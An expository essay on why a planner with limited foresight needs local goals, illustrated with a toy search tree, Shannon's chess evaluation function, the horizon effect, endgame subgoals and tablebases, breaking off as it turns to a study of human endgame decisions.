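# Near and distant goals: when a planner with limited foresight can use a goal

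## When a goal tells an agent what to do next

A planner with limited foresight is an agent, whether a person, an animal or a program, that chooses by working out what its options lead to, but only a limited number of steps ahead. Such an agent may know exactly what it wants and still not know what to do next. In chess, the aim is checkmate, a position in which a king is under attack and cannot escape. None of the twenty legal first moves forces checkmate within the next eight moves, so knowing the aim doesn't help a player who can look only eight moves ahead choose between them. Nearer goals, such as "bring out the knights" and "keep the king safe", do help, because the player can see within a few moves which choices serve them.

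Computer scientists know a version of this as the horizon problem. Course notes from the University of Vermont, *The horizon problem*, describe a program that explores possible moves to a fixed depth. It can miss a very good move because the benefit lies deeper, and it can miss a trap for the same reason. *Planning and Learning with Adaptive Lookahead* (2022) notes that, within a single game of chess, looking ahead gives little information about which move is better in the opening but helps a great deal in intricate middle-game positions.

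### The argument

An agent's *final goal* is the outcome it ultimately wants. A *local goal*, or subgoal, is an intermediate state that the agent pursues because it expects that state to help it reach the final goal. The agent's *search horizon* is the number of steps ahead it can work out before it must choose.

1. An agent chooses between its present options by comparing the outcomes it can foresee from each.
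2. It can foresee outcomes only as far as its search horizon.
3. If the final goal lies beyond the horizon whichever option the agent takes, the goal gives every option the same score.
4. Equal scores cannot rank the options.
5. So learning what the final goal is does not change the present choice.

A goal is *actionable* for an agent if it makes one of the agent's current options look better than another, given how far ahead the agent can search. Checkmate is actionable for a player one move away from it, but not for the same player at the start of the game.

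The conclusion follows from the premises, but the first premise fails for an agent that acts from habit or follows instructions. The third fails for an agent that can score unfinished positions, as most chess programs do with a rule called an evaluation function. It can also fail for an agent that plans backward from the goal, if the steps reach back far enough to connect with the options it has now.

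Options with equal scores may still differ in quality. *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning* (2026) describes a search procedure that outputs a plan, a finding that no plan exists, or a notice that the search has used up its budget. The notice doesn't show whether a plan exists, because one may lie just past the point where the search stopped. Similarly, some first moves in chess may be much better than others, but the player cannot tell which by looking for checkmate.

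A short search horizon is easy to confuse with *discounting*, which means valuing later rewards less. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, in *Agent Design Space*, defines the planning horizon as how far ahead the agent looks when it decides, and calls an agent that looks one step ahead greedy or myopic. This definition doesn't specify how much the agent values the rewards it foresees. Suppose an agent multiplies a reward's value by 0.9 for each step of delay. A win nine steps away is then worth 0.39 of a win now, and if the agent can look that far ahead, it will pick the move that leads there unless it values a nearer reward more. An agent that looks only three steps ahead can't act on that win, even if it doesn't discount later rewards at all.

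The confusion comes from reinforcement learning, in which programs learn from rewards. Work in this field often expresses the planning horizon as 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, so a factor of 0.9 gives a horizon of ten steps. *POMRL* (2022) uses this convention, which makes sense when an agent has estimated its model of the world from few observations, because heavier discounting keeps it from relying on distant predictions that are probably wrong. But the horizon and the discount factor can vary separately. In *Monte Carlo Planning method estimates planning horizons during interactive social exchange* (2015), simulated players plan zero, two or seven steps ahead in a ten-step game, all with a discount factor of 1.

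### What learning a goal is worth

Decision theory has a measure for the fifth step of the argument, the *value of information*. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* traces it to Robert Schlaifer, Howard Raiffa and Ronald Howard, who developed it between 1959 and 1967. For an agent that must choose an action a and could first learn a fact G, it is the expected value of the best choice after learning, minus the value of the best choice without learning:

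value of learning G = E[ max over a of U(a, G) ] − max over a of E[ U(a, G) ]

Here U(a, G) is how well action a turns out if G is the case, and E is the average over what G might be. In the first term the agent learns G before picking an action, while in the second it must pick one action for all cases. Poole and Mackworth (2023), in *The Value of Information and Control*, give the example of deciding whether to take an umbrella. The best policy is worth 77 units with an imperfect forecast and 91 with certain knowledge of the weather, so certainty adds 14.

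Poole and Mackworth point out that the measure is never negative, because an agent can always ignore what it learns, and that it is zero if the best choice is the same whatever the agent learns. The chess player on move one is in this second situation.

The formula assumes that the agent, once informed, can find the best action. For a perfect reasoner, learning the rules and aim of chess is therefore very valuable at the first move. For a limited planner, U has to be the result the agent will actually get with the search it can perform, so the same fact can be very valuable to one agent and worthless to another. The guarantee that information never has negative value also weakens, because it depends on the agent knowing when to ignore what it has learned.

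### A tree of nine steps

In a small example, an agent starts at the root of a tree and goes left or right at each of nine steps, without being able to turn back. The *branching factor*, the average number of options at each step, is 2, so there are 2 to the power 9, or 512, end points. Exactly one of them wins. The agent does not know in advance where the winning end point is, but it recognises a win when it sees one, and it can look three steps ahead.

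An agent that walks at random wins 1 time in 512. Problems like this are also the worst case for a learning program. *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) shows that when only one sequence of actions earns a reward, the program may have to try nearly every sequence.

The agent with three steps of foresight does better, though for most of the journey it behaves like the random walker. At the first fork it can see eight positions, all unfinished, and none looks better than another. The same is true at each of the next five forks. After six steps it stands at one of 64 positions and can see eight end points. If the win is among them, the agent takes it, so it wins 1 time in 64.

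Knowing the final goal raises the chance of winning eightfold for an agent that sees three steps ahead, from 1/512 to 1/64, and the whole gain comes from the last three steps. The formula gives the same answer fork by fork. Suppose the agent will know the goal from the second fork onward in any case, and consider the value of also knowing it at the first. An agent that sees nine steps ahead is certain to win if it knows the goal at the first fork and wins half the time if it has to guess that turn, so the knowledge is worth 1/2. An agent that sees three steps ahead has a 1/64 chance either way, so the knowledge is worth nothing.

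With only three steps of foresight, the agent can do no better at the first fork than choose at random, so its six random moves are not a mistake. *Resource Rationality* (Icard, 2023) treats rational advice as describing the best an agent can do, given what counts as things going well and the limits on the agent's capacities.

The factor of eight is an instance of a general result. In *The Value of Reward Lookahead in Reinforcement Learning*, Merlis, Baudry and Perchet (2024) calculated how much an agent can gain from seeing rewards L steps before it collects them. With A options at each step, the gain can reach a factor of roughly A to the power L, which is 8 for two options and three steps. There is a further factor if the agent can also wait for a good moment to start. They find gains of this order in trees with rare rewards at the end points, where early turns decide what the agent can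 still reach. If an agent's actions don't affect which situation comes next, seeing past the present step adds nothing.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Multi-Step Lookahead Information Via Adaptive Batching* (Merlis, 2026), agents see in advance how chance will fall, whereas the agent in the nine-step tree works out the consequences of a fixed layout. The paper stresses this difference, but the arithmetic of the last three steps is the same. Merlis also shows that when an agent looks can matter as much as how far it sees. If each end point of a nine-step tree has a small independent chance of holding a reward, and one idle step comes before the root, an agent that can see nine steps ahead and waits until the root to look wins more than half the time. An agent that must look at fixed intervals wins at most about 9 per cent of the time, because the idle step puts the intervals out of line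 with the tree and the agent sees the rewards only when it is already partway down.

An agent without a local goal can still get a signal from beyond its horizon by playing random games to the end and counting the wins. Laidlaw and colleagues examined 155 game environments and found that in about two-thirds of them, the action that does best when all later moves are random is also the best action under perfect play. The nine-step tree also has this property, since random play wins one game in 256 after the right first turn and none after the wrong one. But the agent would need to play about 180 random games from the right turn to have an even chance of seeing a single win, so a few trials probably wouldn't show it which turn is right.

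### Adding local goals

Now suppose we mark the correct positions after steps 3 and 6. The agent checks eight positions and walks to the first marker, checks eight more and walks to the second, then checks eight end points and finds the win. It always wins after checking a total of 24 end points, whereas a search of the whole tree would check 512.

Intermediate goals save much more search as the final goal gets farther away. *Landmark-Assisted Monte Carlo Planning* (2025) gives the time for exhaustive search as proportional to b^d, where b is the branching factor and d is the depth of the goal. With k evenly spaced landmarks, this falls at best to b^(d/k) for each landmark. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) describes a safe with ten dials, each with a hundred settings. Opening it by trial and error takes fifty billion billion attempts on average. If a fault makes each dial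 click at its correct setting, the average falls to five hundred.

The agent needs both markers to win reliably. With only the first, it reaches the right position after step 3 but then moves at random for three steps, so it wins 1 time in 8. With only the second, it moves at random for the first three steps and has a 1 in 8 chance of coming within sight of the marker. A local goal beyond the search horizon helps no more than a final goal beyond it. Whether local goals help depends on *goal granularity*, how finely they divide the route, relative to how far the agent can see.

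Simon's clicks are always accurate, and each dial stays right once it is set. Most local goals are less dependable. Suppose the agent commits to each marker it finds, and each is in the right place with probability p, independently of the other. A wrong marker leads to a part of the tree with no win in it, and the agent cannot go back. It therefore wins only if both markers are right, which has probability p². At p = 0.9 that is 0.81, compared with 1/64 without markers. The agent would guess the right one of eight positions 1/8 of the time, so following the markers is worse than guessing when p is below 1/8.

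This threshold is very low because the short-sighted agent has so little to lose. Markers can hurt an agent that sees all nine steps, since it wins every time without them. They could save it work, but if it commits to markers that are right nine times in ten, its chance of success drops from 1 to 0.81.

Committing to landmarks can fail even when every landmark is genuine. *Landmark-Assisted Monte Carlo Planning* notes that a planner that pursues landmarks one at a time may reach one in a way that blocks the next, or the final goal, even though a safe plan existed. An earlier remedy was to drop an unreachable landmark and go straight for the final goal. That works for an agent that can plan that far ahead, but in the nine-step tree, the agent with three steps of foresight would go back to choosing at random.

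### Recognising a goal and knowing the way

The agent in the tree knows its final goal only in the sense that it can tell a win from a loss when it sees one. Simon compares this kind of knowledge, a description of the desired state, to a blueprint, and a description of the process that produces that state to a recipe. In Simon's account, solving a problem means finding the recipe when given the blueprint. The distinction also answers a puzzle from Plato's *Meno*, how anyone can search for an answer without already knowing it, because a person can recognise a solution without knowing how to reach it.

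An agent given the recipe, a list of nine lefts and rights, wins every time without foresight, since it only has to follow one instruction at each fork. The argument about horizons does not apply to this agent, because it no longer compares foreseen outcomes. So whether an agent can use a distant goal depends partly on the form in which it knows the goal. If every end point had an address that listed the turns leading to it, naming the winning end point would also give the agent the route. The rules of chess define checkmate by a test that a player can apply to a finished position, not by the moves that lead to it.

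In the tree, the horizon and the reliability of the markers are given. With a real planner, someone has to find out whether the agent's search can reach the final goal and, if it can't yet, when it will. If the agent is pursuing a local goal, they also have to find out how often achieving it brings the final goal closer, and where the local goal came from, since the agent could not have found it by searching to the end. Simon names two sources of guidance in problem solving: trying paths and noting what happens, and remembering what worked on similar problems. A beginner who brings out the knights relies indirectly on the second, through the experience of players who have seen how such games end.

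## The opening moves of a chess game

A player at the start of a chess game cannot find a forced checkmate by searching for one. The opponent has a choice at every turn, so to show that a first move wins, the player would need a winning answer to every defence, and the number of lines to check multiplies with each move.

*Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) estimates the number of possible chess games. A typical position offers about 30 legal moves, so a move by White and a reply by Black give about 900 possibilities, which Shannon rounded to 1,000. A typical game lasts about 40 moves for each side, which gives 1,000^40, or 10^120, possible games. A machine that worked through one game every microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move. Shannon thought the estimate was low because players usually resign before checkmate, while the machine would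 have to calculate each game through to checkmate.

Even a short search takes a lot of computation. Programmers measure search depth in plies. A *ply* is one move by one player. With 30 options at each ply, a search of eight plies, or four moves for each side, leads to 30^8 end positions, about 6.6 × 10^11. Examining one position per microsecond, a program would need more than a week to finish. A few of those lines end in checkmate, but only because one side blundered.

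### Scoring unfinished positions

Shannon proposed stopping the search after a few moves and scoring the positions reached. In principle, every chess position has an exact value: +1 if White can force a win, −1 if Black can, and 0 if each side can force at least a draw. In Nim, a game in which players take matches from piles, a simple rule distinguishes won positions from lost ones, so a machine can play perfectly by looking one move ahead. Shannon knew of no such rule for chess and doubted that anyone would find one.

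Shannon therefore proposed an approximate evaluation function, which can be written as:

f = 200ΔK + 9ΔQ + 5ΔR + 3(ΔB + ΔN) + ΔP − 0.5(ΔD + ΔS + ΔI) + 0.1ΔM

Each Δ means White's number minus Black's. K, Q, R, B, N and P stand for kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns. D, S and I are doubled, backward and isolated pawns, which are hard to defend. M is mobility, the number of legal moves a side has. The king's 200 points outweigh everything else, so a program will always take a checkmate it can see. Shannon's longer list of factors includes king safety, measured by weak pawns near the king and attacks on the squares around it. The weights 0.5 and 0.1 were rough guesses, and later programs learned their weights from the results of games.

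Each term turns a local goal into a number, so the program can trade one goal against another. For example, ten extra legal moves are worth a pawn. Shannon wanted the function to measure advantages that would probably last beyond the sequences of moves the machine could calculate. The terms are generalizations from experience of many games, and Shannon expected that a counterexample could be found to almost any of them.

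The exact value would be the same for every winning position, whereas Shannon's scores vary among them. This suits a player who makes mistakes, because a win with an extra queen is much easier to complete than a win with an extra pawn.

The program chooses a move by *minimax*, a procedure that passes scores back from the end positions. Low scores favour Black, so the program gives each White move the lowest score among Black's replies, on the assumption that Black will play the best one. It then plays the White move with the highest score. In a deeper search, it alternates between taking the lowest score on Black's turns and the highest on White's, working back from the last ply to the first.

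A two-ply search from the starting position might consider only three moves for each side: pushing the king's pawn two squares, bringing out the king's knight towards the centre, or pushing the left-hand edge pawn (as White sees the board) one square. None of the nine resulting positions is checkmate, so a test that only checks for a win scores them all 0, and White's three moves tie. Material is level and neither side has weak pawns, so Shannon's formula reduces to a tenth of the difference in mobility, the number of moves available to each side. If both sides push the king's pawn, each has 29 moves and the score is 0. If White pushes the edge pawn and Black the king's pawn, White has 19 moves to Black's 30, and the score is −1.1.

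| White's move | Black pushes king's pawn | Black brings out knight | Black pushes edge pawn | Lowest score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Push king's pawn | 0 | +0.8 | +1.1 | 0 |
| Bring out knight | −0.8 | 0 | +0.3 | −0.8 |
| Push edge pawn | −1.1 | −0.3 | 0 | −1.1 |

Minimax picks the king's pawn. A two-ply search can now rank White's first moves, although checkmate is as far away as before. Shannon meant the formula mainly for the middle game. He said the main aim of the first ten moves or so was development, which means getting the pieces to good squares. The mobility term rewards development indirectly, because a piece with open lines in front of it has more moves.

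### What pruning saves

The program can choose the same move after scoring only five of the nine end positions. Once it has found that pushing the king's pawn guarantees at least 0, it can drop the knight move as soon as it finds the reply that holds White to −0.8. The other two replies cannot raise the move's score, because Black would not choose a reply that was better for White. The program can drop the edge pawn move in the same way, after one reply.

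This method is called alpha-beta pruning. Marsland (1991), in *Computer Chess and Search*, gives the smallest number of end positions it can leave to evaluate as 2 × W^(D/2) − 1, where W is the number of options at each ply and D is the depth in plies, for even depths. With three options and two plies, the number is five. With 30 options and eight plies, it is about 1.6 million, roughly 400,000 times fewer than in the full search, so a search that would have taken a week could take less than two seconds.

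At best, pruning doubles the depth a program can reach with the same effort. This happens only if the program examines the best move first at every position, so programmers put a lot of work into guessing which moves to try first. Even then, pruning would leave about 10^60 of Shannon's 10^120 games.

### A program built from separate goals

Shannon's function adds the local goals together. In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon described a program that kept them apart, with goals such as material balance, control of the centre, development and king safety. Rushton and Marsland (1973), in *Current Chess Programs*, explain how it worked:

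1. A first routine examined the position, selected the goals that mattered in it and ranked them by importance.
2. Each selected goal had its own procedure for proposing moves. A development goal, for example, could propose bringing out a knight.
3. An analysis procedure judged whether a proposed move was acceptable. Before scoring a position, the program checked that it was settled with respect to every goal. If it was not, the unsettled goal proposed further moves and the program examined those.
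4. The program played a move if its value passed a set threshold. If no move did, it played the best one it had found.

The program therefore used local goals both to score positions and to select the moves it would consider, which reduced the number of options at each step.

When researchers worked through the program by hand, it seemed to choose opening moves for reasons like those of a human player, but it played weakly. Berliner (1974), in *Chess as Problem Solving*, judged that the programs of the late 1950s could hope to beat only beginners. Chess Programming Wiki's *NSS Chess Program* repeats a story that this one beat a secretary who had learned the game an hour before. The story is weak evidence, though, because it puts the match on an IBM 704, and the program ran on the JOHNNIAC.

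Rushton and Marsland point out that the program's designers never finished it. They also found two faults in its design. The program selected its goals afresh at every turn, so it could not carry a plan from one move to the next. Its goals also generated only single moves, whereas a human player would plan a sequence of moves.

They still preferred goals to evaluation functions. They compared a program guided by scores to a girl lost in a cornfield, who can study the stalks around her but can't see over them to find her way out. They predicted that programs that used an evaluation function to trim the search would never reach master strength.

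Programs reached that strength by another route. Belle, which had special hardware for fast search, earned a US master rating in 1983. In 1980 it had beaten Chaos, one of the few remaining programs that examined only selected moves, in a playoff for the world computer championship. Marsland, by then writing alone, took that result as perhaps the best evidence yet that deeper search more than makes up for an apparent lack of chess knowledge. Belle did not trim its search in the way the prediction described, so its success does not strictly refute the prediction. It does count against the cornfield comparison, because simple local goals were enough once the program could search further ahead.

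### When checkmate comes early

Sometimes checkmate is close even in the opening. In the "scholar's mate", White pushes the king's pawn and brings out a bishop and the queen to aim at f7, a square that only the black king defends. If Black overlooks the threat, White's queen can capture the pawn there on the fourth move, giving checkmate. Just before that move, anyone who can look one ply ahead can act on the final goal without advice about knights or king safety.

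The mating sequence takes seven plies, so an eight-ply search from the starting position includes it. But the mate doesn't raise the minimax value of White's first move, because Black can stop it, for example by pushing a pawn into the queen's path.

A player who expects mistakes will calculate differently. Shannon played a few games against an opponent that chose its moves at random, and usually gave checkmate in four or five moves. In one of these games, Black's queen captured on f2, White's equivalent of f7, on the fourth move. Against such an opponent, a player can rank even early moves by how often they lead to a quick mate. So whether an agent can use a distant goal depends partly on how far it can search and partly on what it assumes about its opponent.

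Checkmate can also guide a player who needs to avoid it. Shannon gives a game in which White moves the f-pawn one square, Black pushes the king's pawn, White pushes the g-pawn two squares, and Black's queen gives checkmate. Before White's second move, a two-ply search with no evaluation function would have found that pushing the g-pawn loses immediately and that other moves do not.

### Losses pushed past the horizon

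The main weakness of local goals in chess is that the search can stop at a misleading point. Suppose White's queen takes Black's queen on the last ply of a search. The evaluation function puts White nine points ahead, although Black is about to recapture. Shannon saw this problem and wanted programs to score only quiet positions, those with no exchange or combination in progress.

The usual way to do this is *quiescence search*. When the main search reaches its limit, the program keeps examining a few forcing moves, mostly captures, until none of them changes the balance, and only then scores the position.

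The small tree above needs this correction. It made the advice to bring out the knights look bad only because the search ended one ply too soon. If White brings out the knight and Black pushes the king's pawn two squares, the knight can take that pawn without losing anything in return. The two-ply search stopped just before the capture and scored the position at −0.8. Searching one more ply includes the capture, which puts White a pawn ahead and changes the score to +0.8. Black's best reply to the knight move is then to bring out a knight too, which scores 0, so White's knight move ties with the king's pawn move for first place.

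A harder problem remains when a program can delay a loss but not prevent it. A delaying move pushes the loss beyond the search horizon, and the program then counts it as avoided. Berliner named this the *horizon effect*.

In Berliner's example, a black pawn attacks White's bishop on the edge of the board. The bishop can retreat one square, but another black pawn will then advance and trap it. A human player can see that White will lose the bishop. Friedel (2020), in *Darkness on the Horizon (1)*, goes through the same position in modern notation. The program searches three plies and then looks only at captures:

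1. It tries the retreat. The bishop moves back, the black pawn advances, and White makes some other move. The search for captures shows that Black wins the bishop, a loss of three points.
2. It tries pushing a pawn to attack a black knight. If Black ignores this and takes the bishop, White takes the knight and material is level.
3. If Black takes the pawn instead, the bishop retreats, and that is the third ply. Black's trapping move would be the fourth. It is not a capture, so the quiescence search leaves it out.
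4. The program concludes that it can save the bishop for one pawn, and plays the pawn move.

On the next turn the threat is still there. The program can delay it again by giving up a rook for a bishop, which loses two more points. By then it has lost three points, the full value of the bishop, and Black can still trap the bishop. Berliner had seen programs do this for five or six moves in a row and go from well ahead to hopelessly behind.

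Keeping the bishop is a good local goal, and the program's estimate of the bishop's value is sound. But the program mistakenly treats the score at the horizon as if it would last, when the advantage disappears one ply later.

The same limit can also make a program take a gain too soon, which Berliner called the positive horizon effect. In one position, White can advance a pawn and force Black to give up a knight to stop the pawn from becoming a queen. If White first made two quiet bishop moves, it would get the new queen without letting Black exchange the knight for the pawn. A three-ply search does not reach that far, so the program takes the smaller gain.

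A local goal can also stop being useful once the program has achieved it. Berliner describes a position in which a five-ply search moves the king to the most central square it can reach, because the evaluation function rewards a central king. On the next turn the king has nowhere better to go, and the program has to move it away. Berliner writes that even a weak human player would see that this gains nothing. The winning plan is to take the king round the side of the board to attack undefended pawns, but the score for centrality doesn't guide the program toward it.

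### How far the remedy goes

Searching deeper doesn't remove the horizon effect. Marsland shows a position in which Black is about to lose the queen but can block the attack with one pawn after another. Each block loses a pawn and uses up two plies, so even an eight-ply search may end with four pawns lost and the queen apparently saved. Some early programs searched their preferred line two plies further, which revealed the trapped bishop but not a threat that took two moves to carry out.

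Another approach is to widen the quiescence search. A search that included pawn moves attacking trapped pieces would have detected the danger to the bishop. But each added kind of move makes the search larger, and including every kind would amount to a deeper full search, which would still have a horizon. In 1991 Marsland still considered the best form of quiescence search an open question, because existing versions handled forks (attacks on two pieces at once) and threats of mate badly.

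Berliner wanted to use the same rules in the main search and the quiescence search, and to let each line end naturally instead of at a fixed depth. His program, CAPS-II, regularly searched ten plies deep, when the best programs of the time reached five. It solved some long tactical problems that were beyond them, but missed others that a shallow search of every move would have solved. It did not play a good complete game.

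Chess Programming Wiki's *Horizon Effect* quotes two programmers who agreed that no cure for the effect is complete. Robert Hyatt said that extending the search in selected lines reduces it, but that a long enough delay can always fool a program. Amir Ban argued that horizon errors usually limit a program's strength more than its search depth does, so reducing them should come first.

Modern engines no longer fail on many of the old examples. Friedel tried a position in which early programs threw away a win by sacrificing pawns to save a doomed rook, and a present-day engine won it easily with a thousandth of a second per move. But engines still need the remedy. *Quiescent Search* (sankethbk, 2026) quotes engine code that searches tactical moves when the main search reaches its limit, with a comment that this is to fight the horizon effect.

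## Chess endgames, where checkmate comes into view

Once most of the pieces are off the board, checkmate may be close enough for a player or program to find by searching. But in some endings with very few pieces, mate is still far away. The best-known example is bishop and knight against a lone king. The stronger side, here White, can force mate from almost any starting position but may need 33 moves, or 65 plies counting Black's replies.

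If White has about 20 options at each turn and Black about five, an eight-ply search produces 100 million lines of play. From a starting position far from mate, that search finds no forced mate. A search of all 65 plies would produce about 2 × 10^65 lines.

### Three stages and the smaller goals inside them

Players learn this mate in three stages:

1. Drive the enemy king from the centre to the edge of the board.
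2. Drive it along the edge to a corner of the colour the bishop moves on.
3. Give checkmate there.

The second stage is necessary because the bishop can't attack corners of the opposite colour, and White can't force mate there. A defender who knows this heads for one of those corners. An evaluation function that rewarded White for driving the king into any corner would therefore help the defender.

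In a standard textbook example the stages take 14, 13 and 6 moves, so a program that searches eight plies (four moves by each side) can't search from the start of any stage to its end. It needs smaller goals, such as the "W manoeuvre", in which the knight visits five squares that trace a W while it helps to push the king along the edge. In one line the knight reaches these squares on moves 1, 4, 6, 13 and 14, so only the fourth square is more than four moves after the previous one.

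In 1923, Daniel Delétang published another method, which confines Black's king to three successively smaller triangles. The bishop guards the long side of each triangle, and White's king and knight cover the gaps. The method isn't the fastest, but a player can check at each stage whether Black's king can escape.

Even strong players make mistakes. In 2001 the grandmaster Vladimir Epishin seemed to try to mate in the wrong corner and eventually stalemated his opponent, which is a draw. In 2013 Anna Ushenina, the women's world champion, missed two chances to finish the second stage. That game ended under the fifty-move rule, which lets a player claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or pawn move.

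### When every safe move scores the same

Suppose a program had the rule Shannon doubted anyone would find, which gives every chess position its exact value. In the bishop and knight ending, nearly every move that keeps both pieces safe and avoids stalemate leaves White with a forced win and therefore scores 1. Unless mate is within its search horizon, the program has no basis for choosing among these moves. It moves its pieces aimlessly, without losing any, until the fifty-move rule ends the game in a draw.

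Engine programmers conclude that a program must measure progress as well as judge the result correctly. The wandering program preserves the win with every move but never delivers checkmate. A cruder function that gave extra points for a king near the correct corner would predict the result less accurately but be more useful for choosing a move.

Discounting is one way to include progress in the score. If a win loses 1 per cent of its value for each move of delay, a mate in 33 moves is worth 0.718 and a mate in 32 is worth 0.725. The program can then rank the two if it knows the distances.

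A program can also get some guidance from its own mistakes. A *value function* gives the expected result from a state under a specified way of playing. If the program uses its own imperfect play, won positions close to mate have a higher value than distant ones because it is more likely to find the mate. This difference shrinks as the program improves. If its win rate rises from 90 to 100 per cent over 30 moves, each move of progress adds only a third of a percentage point on average, which small errors in the evaluation can hide.

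### Advice for a king and rook

Around 1980 Ivan Bratko and Donald Michie developed programs that played endgames from written "advice". Each piece of advice paired a condition to achieve, the "better goal", with a condition to preserve on the way, the "holding goal". The programs looked for a way to reach the better goal whatever the opponent played, while keeping the holding goal true. They worked down a list of advice and acted on the first piece they could satisfy.

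Mate with a king and rook against a lone king takes up to 16 moves, or 31 plies. A simplified version of the advice for this ending has five entries:

1. If the enemy king is on the edge and the kings are close together, look for mate in two moves.
2. Otherwise, use the rook to shrink the area in which the enemy king can move.
3. If that isn't possible, bring your own king closer.
4. If that isn't possible either, make a waiting move that keeps what you have gained.
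5. If none of these works, get the rook between the two kings.

The holding goal is always to keep the rook, and most entries also rule out stalemate. A rook that confines the enemy king to a five-by-six rectangle leaves it 30 squares. If the rook moves in by one line, this falls to 25. The program can check that improvement after a single move, and even the deepest entry needs a search of only a few plies.

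The better goal gives the program a measure of progress, which the verdict alone does not, and the holding goal stops it from shrinking the area in ways that lose the rook. Bratko also proved that a strategy of this kind always forces mate. But a person has to write suitable advice for each ending, and following it may not produce the quickest mate.

### Working backward from every mate

An *endgame tablebase* is a file that gives the result of perfect play for every position with certain pieces, usually together with a distance to victory. Programs build it by working backward. Salant and Spenkuch (2022), in *Complexity and Choice*, set out the procedure, which counts each side's moves separately:

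1. List every legal position with the chosen pieces and mark those in which the side to move is already checkmated. These are "mated in 0".
2. Find the positions from which some move leads to "mated in 0". These are "mate in 1".
3. Find the positions from which every legal move leads to "mate in 1". These are "mated in 2".
4. Repeat the last two steps with larger numbers until no new positions turn up. The remaining positions are draws.

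The winning side needs only one good move at each turn, but that move must win against every reply. The procedure starts with tables for three-piece positions and then adds one piece at a time, because a capture leads to a position in a smaller table.

A player with the finished table needs to look only one ply ahead. Salant and Spenkuch give a position in which White has 23 legal moves, of which three win, ten draw and ten lose. The winning moves lead to mate in 19, 21 and 47 plies, so the player can rank them by distance to mate but not by outcome alone.

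Building a table can take far less work than a forward search because the table includes each position only once. Four pieces can stand on the board in at most about 15 million ways, so the 2 × 10^65 lines in the bishop and knight ending pass through the same few million positions again and again. Each extra piece, however, multiplies the number of positions:

| Pieces, including kings | Legal positions |
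| --- | --- |
| 3 | 368,079 |
| 4 | 125 million |
| 5 | 26 billion |
| 6 | 3.8 trillion |
| 7 | 424 trillion |
| 8 | 38,000 trillion |

The complete seven-piece set takes up 18.4 terabytes, according to *7 piece syzygy tablebases are complete*, by the free chess site Lichess. In February 2026 Lichess announced a partial eight-piece set, described in its *Op1*, which covers positions where a white and a black pawn face each other on the same file. Neither pawn can reach the far side and become another piece without a capture, so the builders could leave out many of the tables they would otherwise have needed. The set fills 63 tebibytes and contains only 1.3 per cent of all eight-piece positions, but about half of the eight-piece endings that players reach in practice. Lichess does not expect a full eight-piece set in the foreseeable future.

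### Choosing what distance to measure

Tablebases measure distance in several ways. Depth to mate counts the moves to checkmate. Depth to conversion counts the moves to checkmate, a winning capture or a winning promotion, whichever comes first. A third measure also stops at winning pawn moves, and Lichess notes that it is the only one of the three that reliably avoids draws under the fifty-move rule.

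Conversion (capturing a piece or promoting a pawn) is a local goal, and pursuing it can delay checkmate. In one position White can mate in two moves with the queen, but a player who minimises depth to conversion will take a rook first and mate in three. The delay is harmless because each conversion preserves the win. The number of possible captures and promotions is limited, so a player who keeps converting must eventually reach checkmate.

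Chess engines look up a position's result and its distance in separate tables. In the widely used Syzygy format, the smaller table records only whether a position is won, drawn or lost, and an engine consults it many times during a search. The larger table records distances, and the engine uses it to choose the move it plays.

### Searching from both ends

An agent can also search forward from its present state and backward from the goal until the two searches meet. If there are b options at each step and the goal is d steps away, two searches that meet halfway examine about 2b^(d/2) lines in total, compared with about b^d for a forward search alone. With ten options and twelve steps, that is about two million lines instead of a trillion.

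The agent needs an actual goal state to start from, not just a test that recognises the goal. It must be able to work out which states could have come just before a given one, and these must not far outnumber the options going forward. It also has to store the states one search has reached so that it can notice when the other search reaches them.

In the earlier nine-step tree, each position has only one predecessor, so an agent that knew the winning end point could trace the route back from it without searching forward.

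*Working Backward* describes a puzzle that has a short proof because its positions have few predecessors. Three riders must conquer a network of towns, and they can take most towns only if they already hold two towns with roads leading there. Most students reasoned forward to try to show that three riders were too few, and many overlooked possibilities such as riders going back to the start. A few reasoned backward from the last town. The step before it had only one possible arrangement of riders, up to symmetry, and so did each earlier step, back to an arrangement that three riders could never reach.

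In chess the simple formula no longer applies, because a line from the starting position to checkmate covers only one of the opponent's defences. Engines still gain from combining forward and backward search. They search forward from a position with many pieces and stop wherever captures lead into a tablebase, built in advance by working backward from mate.

### Wins that nobody can follow

The longest forced mate takes 262 moves with six pieces and 549 with seven. Marc Bourzutschky examined all the eight-piece endings without pawns and found a maximum of 584. ChessBase's *8 piece endgame tablebases first findings and interview* (2022) reports that people had expected more than 1,000 moves with eight pieces.

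These records use different measures. Bourzutschky prefers to measure depth to conversion, so the 584 moves lead to a decisive change of material or to mate, and a mate that follows a conversion takes longer. He argues that counting to mate can inflate a record with preliminary captures or promotions. In the 549-move win, for example, White promotes a pawn to a knight after six moves, and the real difficulty begins only then. The seven-piece record is 517 moves when measured to the first winning capture. *Tablebase revelations* (2026) adds that the 584-move win is of purely theoretical interest, because the players would have to ignore the fifty-move rule.

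To win such an ending without the table, a person would need to know why one move shortens the distance and another lengthens it, but the table gives only the distance. In a position from ChessBase's *Cooks and finds with 8 piece tablebases*, White's king has to retrace its path and then cross to the other side of the board, and White wins a bishop after 273 perfect moves. A player watching the king retreat would see no sign of progress. The chess writer Tim Krabbé replayed some of the long six-piece wins and thought a grandmaster would understand them no better than a beginner.

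People can sometimes extract a plan from a tablebase. The grandmaster John Nunn wrote three books on endings based on detailed tablebase analysis. But someone has to find patterns in the numbers and turn them into goals that a player can check at the board. Delétang's triangles are such goals, although a tablebase would often give a faster mate.

### How people choose endgame moves

Tablebases give the true result of every move, so researchers can use them to measure how well people judge positions at different distances from mate. *Complexity and Satisficing* (Salant and Spenkuch, 2024) examines about 227 million decisions by some 237,000 experienced players in rated Lichess games between 2013 and 2020. Each position had at most six pieces, with at least one winning move and at least one that did not win.

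They measured the complexity of a move in two ways. *Depth* is the number of plies to mate if the winner forces it as quickly as possible and the loser delays it as long as possible. *Width* is the number of replies the move leaves the opponent.

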